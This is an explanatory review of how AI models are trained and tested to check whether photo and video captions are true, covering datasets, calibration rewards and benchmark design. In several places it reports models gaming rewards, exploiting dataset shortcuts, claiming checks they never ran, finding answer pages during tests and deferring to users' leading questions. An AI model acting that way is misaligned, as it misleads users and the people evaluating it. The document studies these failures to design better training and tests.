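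Developers can restrict verdicts under either document. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude tell it to decline certain questions, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI's 2025 text tells the model not to apply a developer's instructions quietly if that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential. A news app could therefore limit its assistant to offering leads, but the assistant should normally tell the user about that limit so they don't assume the lack of a verdict means the evidence is unclear.

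Models don't always follow these documents. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover the whole document, including personality and tone, so they are weak evidence of how often a model overstates the evidence about a video.

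## Training a model to verify footage

A developer can get a model to perform these checks by writing them into its instructions, training it on examples, or both. The results of training depend heavily on the examples, and models trained on the first large collections learned to do something other than check facts.

### Early systems and their shortcuts

Researchers had too few labelled miscaptioned photos to train a large model, so they made their own. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, took captioned photos from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post and used a program to swap the pictures. The program looked for plausible replacements, such as another photo of the same person or the same kind of scene. In one example, it paired a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake with a photo of a highway destroyed by an earthquake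 in Chile.

The standard version of NewsCLIPpings has about 71,000 training pairs of photos and captions. Each caption appears once with its own photo and once with another, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether a pair is genuine. Luo and colleagues had found that models could rely on wording alone in an older dataset, where a program had changed the names in news articles. On one task, a text-only model scored 90%, compared with 93% for a system that used both pictures and text.

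Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) used these pairs to train *SNIFFER*, an open model, in two stages. It first learned to describe news photos with specific names instead of "a man" or "a woman". It then learned to explain mismatches by training on 35,536 explanations that GPT-4 wrote by comparing the true and false captions, without seeing the photos. SNIFFER also checked captions against web pages found with a reverse image search. It did well on NewsCLIPpings (88.4%) but missed most of the real-world false captions in the COVE comparison.

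Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues showed in *Similarity over Factuality* (2024) that a program could match SNIFFER's score without checking any facts. They compared each photo, its caption, and the closest photo and text from a web search with one another, which gave six similarity scores. A small classifier that received only these scores was right 90.0% of the time. The similarity between photo and caption alone was enough for 80.7%.

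The way the dataset was made explains both results. A replacement photo rarely fits a caption as well as the original did. Luo and colleagues tried to filter out this difference, but they used a smaller version of the similarity model. Because the photos came from major news outlets, a search for a true pair also often returned the original article, with nearly the same picture and text. The classifier could simply learn that a close match means a true caption.

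That rule fails when someone changes one detail in an otherwise accurate caption. On VERITE, a set of 1,000 labelled cases, the classifier caught 71% of photos from another event but only 12% of captions with a falsified detail, such as the wrong person or date. These false captions tended to resemble the text found on the web more closely than the true captions did.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a collection of written news in which no publisher has both true and false articles, so a model that learns each publisher's style scores as well as one that checks facts. The larger model in the study learned the style more precisely and lost 2.5 times as much average precision as a simple model when style no longer helped.

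Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against training or testing only on automatically made pairs of images and captions. Researchers continued to use NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of such pairs, for example in *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025).

### Better training cases

A better collection would pair each clip with a true and a false caption, and use each caption with more than one clip.

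| | "Manila, July 2024" | "Houston, June 2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of the Manila flood | True | False |
| Clip of the Houston flood | False | True |

A model that looks at only the clip or only the caption can't do better than 50% on these four cases. Many pairs should differ in a single detail, such as the date or the cause, because the similarity classifier failed on such pairs. True and false captions should come from the same kinds of writers. A model trained on 5Pils-OOC, for example, might just learn to recognize GPT-4's style in the true captions.

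The developer should take the false captions mostly from real posts in fact-check archives. For true captions, the developer needs credited news photos and witnesses' videos that reporters have traced. In most cases, the developer should remove the published fact check from the search results, or the model may learn only to look it up. All versions of one event should go into the same set, either training or test.

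Some training cases should have "unresolved" as the right answer. A developer could create one by hiding the page that has the older copy of the footage, which would change the right answer from "refuted" to "unresolved". A person would have to check that no other clue still settled the matter. Hiding the photographer's page could likewise make a true caption "unresolved". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) created uncertainty in a similar way with written questions. Each question depended on two paragraphs, and they removed neither, one or both.

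### How EviScene learns to investigate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, trained a model on whole investigations rather than only on verdicts. Their agent receives an image without a caption and decides whether the facts support or refute the situation it shows. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes a short note on what the last result established, what is still open and what to do next.
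2. It calls one tool. Visual tools read text or enlarge part of the image, retrieval tools search with words or with the image, and evidence tools open pages or compare two pictures.
3. The system adds the raw result to the history, even if the search was empty or failed.
4. The loop continues until the model decides to stop or has used 24 actions.
5. The model writes a verdict and an explanation that cites the results it relied on.

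According to the agent's instructions, a search result is only a lead until the model has inspected it, and an empty search doesn't prove that an image is false. The system blocks fact-checking sites.

The training examples came from a teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, which worked through the same loop. It had up to three attempts at each training image, and Wang and colleagues kept the first that passed a review. The reviewing model checked whether the evidence justified the conclusion and whether the teacher had kept repeating failed steps. This produced 4,872 trajectories from 8,647 images. Apparently no attempt passed for about 44% of the images, so the hardest cases are probably underrepresented.

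Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce these trajectories. During training, tool calls and the final report counted twice as much as the reasoning notes, and tool results didn't count. The small model therefore learned to read search results without practising writing them, which seems wise because models sometimes claim checks they never ran.

The last stage, self-distillation, trains the model on corrected versions of its own mistakes:

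1. The current model investigates some images, and the researchers keep a frozen copy of it.
2. Gemini 3.7 Flash looks through a failed investigation for the earliest mistake that the model could have recovered from.
3. Gemini writes a hint about procedure that doesn't give away the answer or the exact search to run.
4. The frozen copy continues from that point with the hint. The researchers use the result only if it corrects the mistake and leads to a correct, well-supported report.
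5. The model learns to make the corrected decision without the hint, by matching the probabilities that the frozen copy gave to the likeliest next words.

Suppose an image shows a minister opening a hospital, and the model accepts an article about the minister's visit to the building site a year earlier. The hint might be to check whether the article describes the same stage of the project. Correcting the earliest mistake matters because later steps build on it, and a model that has chosen the wrong visit will keep searching for articles about that visit. The training also includes good decisions from successful investigations, so that the model keeps making them.

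### What the training changed

The test set had 377 supported and 1,150 refuted images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported images and the share of refuted images that were correctly recognized. The last column counts only correct verdicts for which the answer gave enough evidence.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Balanced accuracy | Supported images recognized | Refuted images recognized | Correct with sufficient evidence |
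|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 65.7% | 79.1% | 52.4% | 1.7% |
| Tools, no training (base) | 72.3% | 51.2% | 93.5% | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.8% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned and self-distilled (full) | 79.1% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 52.3% |

With tools but no training, the model wrongly rejected 184 of the 377 supported images, while the full version wrongly rejected 75. But the full version missed 253 refuted images, compared with 75 for the untrained model. Because most of the test images were refuted, the full version had lower plain accuracy, at 78.5% compared with 83.0%.

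Training mainly made the model less inclined to call posts false. On the *d′* scale that Zhang and Wang used for locations, where 0 means no ability to tell true from false, these results work out at about 0.9 without tools, 1.5 with tools and 1.6 after full training. Most of the improvement in that ability therefore came from the tools. The training is still useful for an assistant that gets many questions about accurate posts, because the base version would wrongly debunk many of them.

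The evidence improved more clearly, with the base version giving enough evidence for about 52% of its correct verdicts and the full version for about 67%. The small model also did better than its teacher, which scored 71.7% for balanced accuracy and 43.3% for correct verdicts with sufficient evidence. One likely reason is that it learned only from investigations that had passed review.

Self-distillation added only 0.2 points of balanced accuracy and 1.8 points of evidence sufficiency. Gemini 3.7 Flash helped with this stage and graded the final test, so part of that small gain could come from the model learning to give answers that Gemini scores highly.

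Wang and colleagues also switched off one group of tools at a time in the full version:

| Tools removed | Loss in balanced accuracy | Loss in evidence sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Image retrieval | 4.5 points | 12.3 points |
| Opening pages and comparing pictures | 2.5 points | 6.2 points |

Each loss was much larger for evidence than for verdicts, so a test of verdicts alone would understate what the tools contribute. The model wasn't retrained for any of these conditions, and retraining might have improved its use of the remaining tools.

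### Why this transfers only partly to captions

EviScene takes no caption as input, so it doesn't learn to split a caption into claims or to describe the footage before reading the caption. It handles only still images and has to choose between "supported" and "refuted". The reviewers removed unresolved cases from EviLens, the dataset behind it.

Image generators also produced 8,246 of the 10,174 images in EviLens. (A generated picture counts as supported if it shows something that really happened.) A newly generated picture has no photographer and no older copy online, so these cases give a model little practice with the evidence that often shows a real photo has a false caption.

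The 289 test images from the web are closer to the real task, though some of them are synthetic too. Training raised balanced accuracy on these images from 73.3% to 77.2% and evidence sufficiency from 38.4% to 50.2%, so the improvement isn't limited to the generated pictures.

Results on synthetic images can be very misleading. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained models on generated images to tell whether an image was meant as humor, art or misinformation. Accuracy reached 96.6% on similar generated images, but at most 71.6% on AI images that people had posted. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers made synthetic versions of photos of bears and big cats, then deliberately trained a classifier to label the synthetic versions correctly and the real photos wrongly. A test on synthetic images alone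 would not have revealed the errors on real photos.

EviScene's training method could still work for miscaptioned media. A developer would need to replace most of the data with real footage, add captions and video, and allow "unresolved" as a verdict.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The choice of reward therefore affects whether the model learns to admit uncertainty.

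Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring trains models to guess when they are unsure. A right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so even a model that is only 5% sure scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Search tools don't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever a search fails to settle the question.

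Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to penalize wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake.) A model that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

At 60% confidence, answering earns −0.6, so abstaining is better. It breaks even at 75% and earns +0.6 at 90%.

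Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers but not for abstaining, and the same scoring can also serve as a training reward. A developer could set a higher penalty for rejecting a true caption than for accepting a false one. A model that is rarely right at first may learn to abstain every time and get no practice at answering. Starting with small penalties and raising them later might prevent that.

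### Rewards for honest confidence

A threshold teaches a model when to answer, but not how to tell "probably" from "almost certainly". Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer and rewarded it with

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60% and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Honest confidence always earns the most, and the average reward is then *p*², so finding a better answer still pays.

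Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the questions with missing paragraphs. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with RLCR. That is a big improvement, but a developer would still have to test the model's confidence on real captions.

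Search makes calibration harder. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers to one set of questions was 0.88 without search and 0.95 after training with search. Tools that run code had the opposite effect. The researchers think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something, which the model mistakes for evidence.

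When Xuan and colleagues used the RLCR reward to train this search agent, calibration improved a lot but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under this reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a right answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid losses by giving a poor answer and admitting that it is probably wrong. Their alternative keeps the two outcomes apart:

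- a right answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- a wrong answer earns −*β*₂*q*²

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much the model's stated confidence affects its reward. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two weights are equal, the model still earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 with the ordinary reward to 0.30, which is still high.

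Rewarding calibration alone is worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports several experiments in which models trained only on the Brier score were almost perfectly calibrated but right less than 2% of the time. A model can achieve this calibration by answering wrongly and reporting almost no confidence.

The newest work adds other signals. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence stated during a model's reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards coverage at set levels of risk, meaning how many questions a model answers while keeping errors below a limit. Removing the Brier term from that reward did little harm and sometimes helped. Coverage suits caption checking because users want as many answers as possible without frequent false debunks.

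### A reward for checking captions

None of these rewards considers whether the model describes its own work truthfully. A reward for caption checking could cover the verdict, the evidence and the account of steps. The following version is a proposal that still needs testing. For each caption claim, the model would receive:

- +1 for a right verdict with a link to evidence that settles it
- 0 for abstaining, or for a right verdict without enough evidence
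- −3 for a wrong verdict, or for a definite verdict when the right answer is "unresolved"
- a further −2 if the answer reports a check that isn't in the log

Suppose the invented Manila clip has the caption "Houston this morning", and a search can find the copy from July 2024.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "No, this account posted the clip in July 2024", with a working link | +1 |
| "No, this is old footage", with no link | 0 |
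| "I can't tell where this was filmed" | 0 |
| The first answer, plus a description of three searches that never happened | −1 |
| "Yes, this is Houston" | −3 |

The penalty for an invented check is larger than the reward for a good answer, so a good answer can't make up for an invented check that the grader catches. The developer could also train the model's stated confidence by subtracting a small Brier term from the reward for each definite verdict. The term should be small enough that a wrong answer never scores better than a right one.

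Models tend to find ways to score well without doing the task, and each part of this reward invites that.

| Part | How a model could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Abstain on every hard case, or split a caption into many easy claims | Track how many solvable cases it answers, and fix the list of claims in advance |
| Evidence | Cite twenty links in the hope that one is enough | Make the answer name the deciding page, and have the grader open it |
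| Account of steps | Leave out the steps, or run pointless searches just to list them | Require an account of the deciding step, and give no credit for the number of searches |

The evidence part of the score is probably the hardest to protect from tricks. Code can compare an answer with a log, but judging whether a page settles a claim usually takes another model, and that model can also mistake a similar street for the same one. Training would then reward answers based on convincing lookalikes. People should regularly check a sample of the highest-scoring answers, because successful tricks tend to show up there.

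The log check is also incomplete, because it shows whether the model ran a reverse image search but not whether it looked carefully at the results. Some training cases should therefore include a lookalike among the results, so that the model earns the point only if it notices the difference.

### Written instructions instead of training

Writing instructions for a model takes much less work than training it. Mike Caulfield, who ran an AI agent on 82 photos from X, has also written verification prompts that guide a chatbot through steps such as tracing a claim to its original context. Anyone can read such a prompt, and a developer can correct a bad rule the same day, while correcting a fault learned in training may require new data and another training run.

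EviScene suggests that instructions and tools can improve verification a lot without training. They raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct, sufficiently supported verdicts from 1.7% to 42.9%, and training added another 9.4 points, bringing it to 52.3%. GPT-5.5, with the same instructions and tools but no special training, came close at 50.5%. Lai and Huang's two-step method, which has a model describe a picture before reading the accompanying text, also needed no training.

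Instructions were less effective at correcting a model's leaning. The base version was instructed that an empty search doesn't prove an image false, but it still rejected almost half of the supported images. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 70% of them.

Instructions also did little to improve calibration in the one direct comparison. Damani and colleagues asked a model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without this extra reasoning and 0.03 with it. The comparison used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may respond better to such instructions.

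A developer with access to a strong model should therefore start with written instructions and test them on paired captions. Training is worthwhile if the model still debunks too many true captions or overstates its confidence, or if the developer needs a smaller, cheaper model. A strong model that follows the instructions can produce the trajectories for training the smaller one, as EviScene's teacher did.

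## Measuring whether a model verifies footage well

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether training or written instructions have made a model better at checking captions, because a model can score well without checking anything. The case may have been in its training data, or the model may find someone else's verdict online. On most collections of fact checks, it can also score well by calling every caption false.

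### Keeping the answers out of the test

Test posts should be newer than the model's training cutoff, but even a new post may be easy to judge from older information. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 and had six models write a fact check of each one from memory. They compared the evidence in these articles with that in the professional fact checks. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims could probably be answered from information in its training data. One of these was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, which a model can reject using his year of birth and the minimum age for senators.

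When the models could also search the web, all six did better on the claims they could answer from memory, by up to 11.3 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict). Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on those claims, and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the rest.

This problem is probably worse for miscaptioned footage, because new posts often reuse old photos and videos. A post from last week may contain a 2019 photo that appeared in the training data hundreds of times. Recognizing that photo is useful to users, but it reveals little about how the model handles new footage. A test should therefore record when both the footage and the post first appeared, and report separate results for footage newer than the model's training cutoff.

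A search tool can also return pages that didn't exist when the post appeared. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effect on written claims. Qwen3-14B judged 78.2% of the claims correctly when it received only evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% when it received all the evidence. Part of that gap arose because Lu and Setiawan could find no evidence dated before the claim for more than half of the claims. For claims that did have earlier evidence, adding later evidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

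Search engines' date filters can let through information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, retrieving about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One article from 2016 had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, dated copies of web pages. A developer can make these by saving the search results, including those from reverse image searches, on the day the post enters the test.

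As in training, the developer should block published fact checks in the main test, along with any copies of the test. Agents can easily find such material. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled medical exam questions. A second run can allow fact checks, since finding a good one is useful to a user. The developer should keep the two results separate, because chatbots in Full Fact's trial did much better once Full Fact's articles were online.

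### Why always answering "refuted" looks good

Raw accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognize true claims. In another experiment, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 written claims without evidence, then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders and asked again. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims the model recognized fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. Rejecting nearly everything barely lowered the model's accuracy because most of the claims were false. A program that always answered "false" would have scored 67.9%.

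The imbalance is greater in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, where teams checked 352 real claims that came with images. The right answer was "refuted" for 78.1% of them, "supported" for 13.9%, "not enough evidence" for 6.0% and "conflicting evidence" for 2.0%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have a raw accuracy of 78.1%. Its average accuracy across the four verdicts would be 25%, the same as random guessing, because it would get every claim in the other three categories wrong.

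The organizers guard against this by requiring evidence. A correct verdict counts only if the system also submits more than 30% of the evidence the human checkers found. If the checkers relied on three facts, finding one of them is enough. A program that answered "refuted" without evidence would score 0. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, compared with 0.1136 for the organizers' baseline.

The requirement doesn't remove the imbalance, though. HUMANE scored 0.57 on the refuted claims. If it had submitted the same evidence but answered "refuted" every time, it would have scored at least 0.781 × 0.57, or about 0.45, well ahead of the third-placed team's 0.3466.

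The teams did worst on claims where the right answer was "not enough evidence". HUMANE got none of these roughly 21 claims right, and the baseline did best, with about four. The competition is also weak evidence of how well the systems verify new posts, since only 22 of the claims dated from after January 2025, the training cutoff of the model HUMANE used.

### What the VeriTaS scores mean

VeriTaS deals with the imbalance by including equal numbers of sound and unsound claims. Rothermel and colleagues have so far released 25,000 claims, 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2026. They come in 54 languages, with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. The main measure is the mean squared error on the scale from −1 (unsound) to +1 (sound):

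MSE = average of (model's score − correct score)²

If the correct score is +1, answers of +1, 0 and −1 have squared errors of 0, 1 and 4. Always answering 0 gives a mean squared error (MSE) of about 1, and always answering −1 gives about 2, because half the claims are sound. If every correct score were exactly −1 or +1, the MSE would be four times the Brier score, so it also rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly. Rothermel and colleagues treat an MSE of 0.1 as a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking.

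These results are for the first quarter of 2026, after the training cutoff of every model tested. Lower is better, and the last four columns show results with search.

| Model | No search | Search | Images | Videos | Sound claims | Unsound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
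| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.263 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.271 | 0.437 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.328 | 0.429 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.335 | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.141 | 0.702 | 1.362 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.904 | 1.032 | 0.707 |

Search cut Claude Opus 4.6's error from 0.453 to 0.183, about the score a model would get if it judged one claim in 22 completely wrong and the rest perfectly right. Search also helped most of the other models a lot, but not GPT-4o.

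With search, the six best models all did worse on videos than on images. Missing frames can't fully explain this, because the Gemini models received the full video, rather than five frames and a transcript, and still did worse on videos.

The last two columns show which models lean towards debunking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was almost five times as high on sound claims as on unsound ones. Loki, a specialized fact-checking system, leaned much further that way when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its error on sound claims was 3.195, and a system that confidently rejected every sound claim would score 4.

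The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash put 81.4% of the claims in the right category (sound, unsound or not enough information), compared with 62.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude had the lower squared error, apparently because it gave cautious scores when it couldn't determine the answer.

To see the effect of training data, Rothermel and colleagues also tested the models without search on 2,500 claims from all 25 quarters. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims before a model's training cutoff to above 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose for text-only claims, which rules out the growing share of videos as the cause.

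Rothermel and colleagues therefore consider only the newest quarter generally suitable for a reliable test. They have promised quarterly updates until at least the end of 2028, but as of early December 2026, no results for a later quarter appear to be public. Models released since the spring may have been trained on claims from the first quarter, so a good score on that quarter would be weaker evidence of their ability to verify claims.

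The published VeriTaS results also don't separate miscaptioned footage from AI-generated pictures or false statements. The scoring covers only the verdict, so a lucky guess counts as much as a well-supported answer.

### Where the true claims come from

Only about 0.3% of archived fact checks concern sound claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had to create most of their sound examples. They used language models to rewrite about 32,000 unsound claims as sound ones, based on the explanation of what was wrong, and kept the same photo or video. Other models removed the 23% that nobody would plausibly share, such as overly specific claims. The researchers scored the rest the same way as the original claims and kept about 17,000.

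A model could learn to recognize the style of these corrected claims instead of checking them. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on 147 sound claims that people had actually made with results on 300 corrected ones. GPT-5.2's error was 0.577 on the real claims and 0.460 on the corrected ones, so it may have found the corrected ones a little easier. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both (0.264 and 0.270). These results are fairly reassuring for off-the-shelf models, but the researchers warn that a model fine-tuned on such data might still exploit the style.

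The subject matter may be a bigger distortion. Corrected claims concern footage already used to mislead people, while most true captions describe an ordinary fire, match or protest that no fact-checker looked at. VeriTaS may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model would debunk everyday news footage. Each corrected claim also replaces its original, so the released data doesn't show whether a model can tell a true caption from a false one on the same clip.

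### A test plan for a developer

A developer can fill these gaps with a fairly small private test. For example, a 200-case test could show each of 90 clips once with a true caption and once with a false one, and add 20 posts that the available evidence can't settle. Some of the true captions should come from ordinary news footage.

The model should see each case in a new conversation. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which tests whether images agree with facts about the world, does this and pairs cases only for scoring. It also switches off reverse image search, because finding the source image could reveal the answer. A caption test should leave reverse image search on, since finding the source is the skill the developer wants to measure.

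The developer can then change one condition at a time:

- **Wording.** The neutral version is "Does this video show what the caption says?" One leading version is "This is Houston this morning, isn't it?" and the other is "This is old footage, isn't it?"
- **Repetition.** Each case runs five times with the same input. A model that gives the right city three times out of five isn't reliable, even if the first answer was correct.
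- **Format.** The same footage arrives as an original file and as a screenshot of the post. Chatbots in the Tow Center's test sometimes gave different answers for the two.
- **Search.** The model answers without search, with search, and with the deciding page already supplied.

The leading questions are worth including because a user's stated opinion can sway a model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found this in all 14 models it tested, using 42,000 questions, and the effect was strongest when the opinion was presented as shared, as in "we think". *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) compares how far a model agrees with a view when the wording nudges it towards or away from that view. For captions, the developer can take the share of cases the model calls "supported" when asked the "Houston" question and subtract the share when asked the "old footage" question. The difference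 should be close to zero for a careful model.

Most of the test should still use neutral wording. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) sorted 85 questions about misleading posts in Japan. Of these, 71 were neutral, nine attributed the claim to someone else and only five invited agreement.

Giving the model the page that settles whether a caption is true shows whether it failed at searching or at judging the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), which covers written claims, replacing the systems' own evidence with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. A developer who sees a similar gain should improve the search tools before retraining the model.

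The opposite experiment is to remove the page the model cited and ask again. If the verdict stays the same and no other evidence supports it, the verdict didn't depend on that page. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on written claims can stay the same after evidence is removed, partly because the models rely on information from their training.

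Testing every combination would take thousands of runs, so the developer could use all 200 cases for the main condition and about 50 for each variation. When working out how precise the results are, the developer shouldn't count five runs of one case as five separate cases.

### One scorecard

Suppose a model gives a definite verdict in 120 of the 200 cases and gets 114 of them right. Its accuracy is 95% (114 / 120) at 60% coverage, meaning the share of cases it answered (120 / 200). Neither number is informative without the other, since a model could reach 100% accuracy by answering a single easy case. The full results might look like this:

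| Right answer | Model said "supported" | Model said "refuted" | Model abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 46 | 3 | 41 | 90 |
| Refuted | 1 | 68 | 21 | 90 |
| Unresolved | 1 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 72 | 80 | 200 |

Each type of error has its own rate:

| Error | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False debunk | True captions called false / all true captions | 3 / 90 = 3.3% |
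| False caption accepted | False captions called true / all false captions | 1 / 90 = 1.1% |
| Overclaim | Definite verdicts on unresolved cases / all unresolved cases | 2 / 20 = 10% |
| Needless abstention | Abstentions on solvable cases / all solvable cases | 62 / 180 = 34% |

The model caught 68 of the 90 false captions but confirmed only 46 of the 90 true ones, a weakness that the 95% doesn't show. It therefore judged both captions correctly for at most 46 of the 90 clips. The developer should find out why it abstains so often on true captions. It may be treating the lack of a published confirmation as a reason for doubt.

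The rates are also imprecise because there are so few errors. Three false debunks in 90 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a new version with only one false debunk isn't necessarily better.

Suppose a second model answers 170 cases and gets 153 right, which is 90% accuracy at 85% coverage. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the second model scores 102 and the first scores 96. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the second model scores −17 and the first scores 54. The developer should choose the penalty before seeing the results, based on the harm a mistake would do.

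If the test scores each caption claim separately, the developer should also report the results for the claim that matters most. A model that gets the weather and the street right but the city wrong has failed to check the caption. Niwa and colleagues found that all six models they tested were less accurate on statements that directly answered the question than on side details, a difference that the average over all statements did not show.

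### Confidence and the tool log

To measure calibration, the developer sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

calibration error = sum of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the 120 answers fall into two groups.

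| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 96 (96%) | 3 points |
| 80% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is (100/120 × 3) + (20/120 × 10), or about 4 points. The model was overconfident by 3 points in the group of 100 answers and too cautious by 10 points in the group of 20. Comparing the average confidence over all 120 answers (95.8%) with the overall accuracy (95%) hides most of this error, because the two groups' errors are in opposite directions. If the assistant uses words instead of numbers, the developer can group the answers by "almost certainly" and "probably" and check how often each was right.

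The same groups show how accuracy changes with coverage, the share of cases the model answers. If the model had answered only when it was 99% confident, it would have answered 50% of cases and been right on 96% of those. Accuracy would have risen by only one percentage point while the number of answers fell by a sixth, which suggests that the model's confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With more confidence levels, the developer can plot accuracy against coverage and choose a cut-off.

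The test should also compare every check that an answer describes with the tool log. If 200 answers describe 300 checks and nine of those checks have no matching tool call, the rate of invented checks is 3%. The developer should also count the answers with at least one invented check, because all nine might come from a single answer. Failed calls should be treated separately, because an answer that reports "no older copy" after a search timed out is misleading even though the log contains the search. Comparisons the model makes by eye leave no tool call, so a person has to check some of those against the pictures.

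### How far to trust a model as grader

Models that grade evidence, like the one Wang and colleagues used for EviScene, can be unreliable on individual answers. In the AVerImaTeC shared task, people rated how well the submitted evidence covered the reference evidence. Two people's ratings had a correlation of about 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between people's ratings and those of the grading model, Gemma-3-27B, was 0.31.

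The correlation for HUMANE's evidence was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, but the grader compared it with reference evidence that sometimes included images, which the human raters often considered unnecessary. A grader that depends on one reference answer can easily mark down a different answer that is just as good.

The organizers point out that the human raters and the grader ranked the teams in much the same order, with HUMANE first in both rankings. But the raters gave AIC CTU's evidence a slightly higher average than ADA-AGGR's (3.84 and 3.50 out of 5), while the grader put ADA-AGGR well ahead. This suggests that a model grader is better at separating good systems from bad ones than at choosing between two good ones. It doesn't show that the official order was wrong, because the samples were small and didn't represent each team's typical answers.

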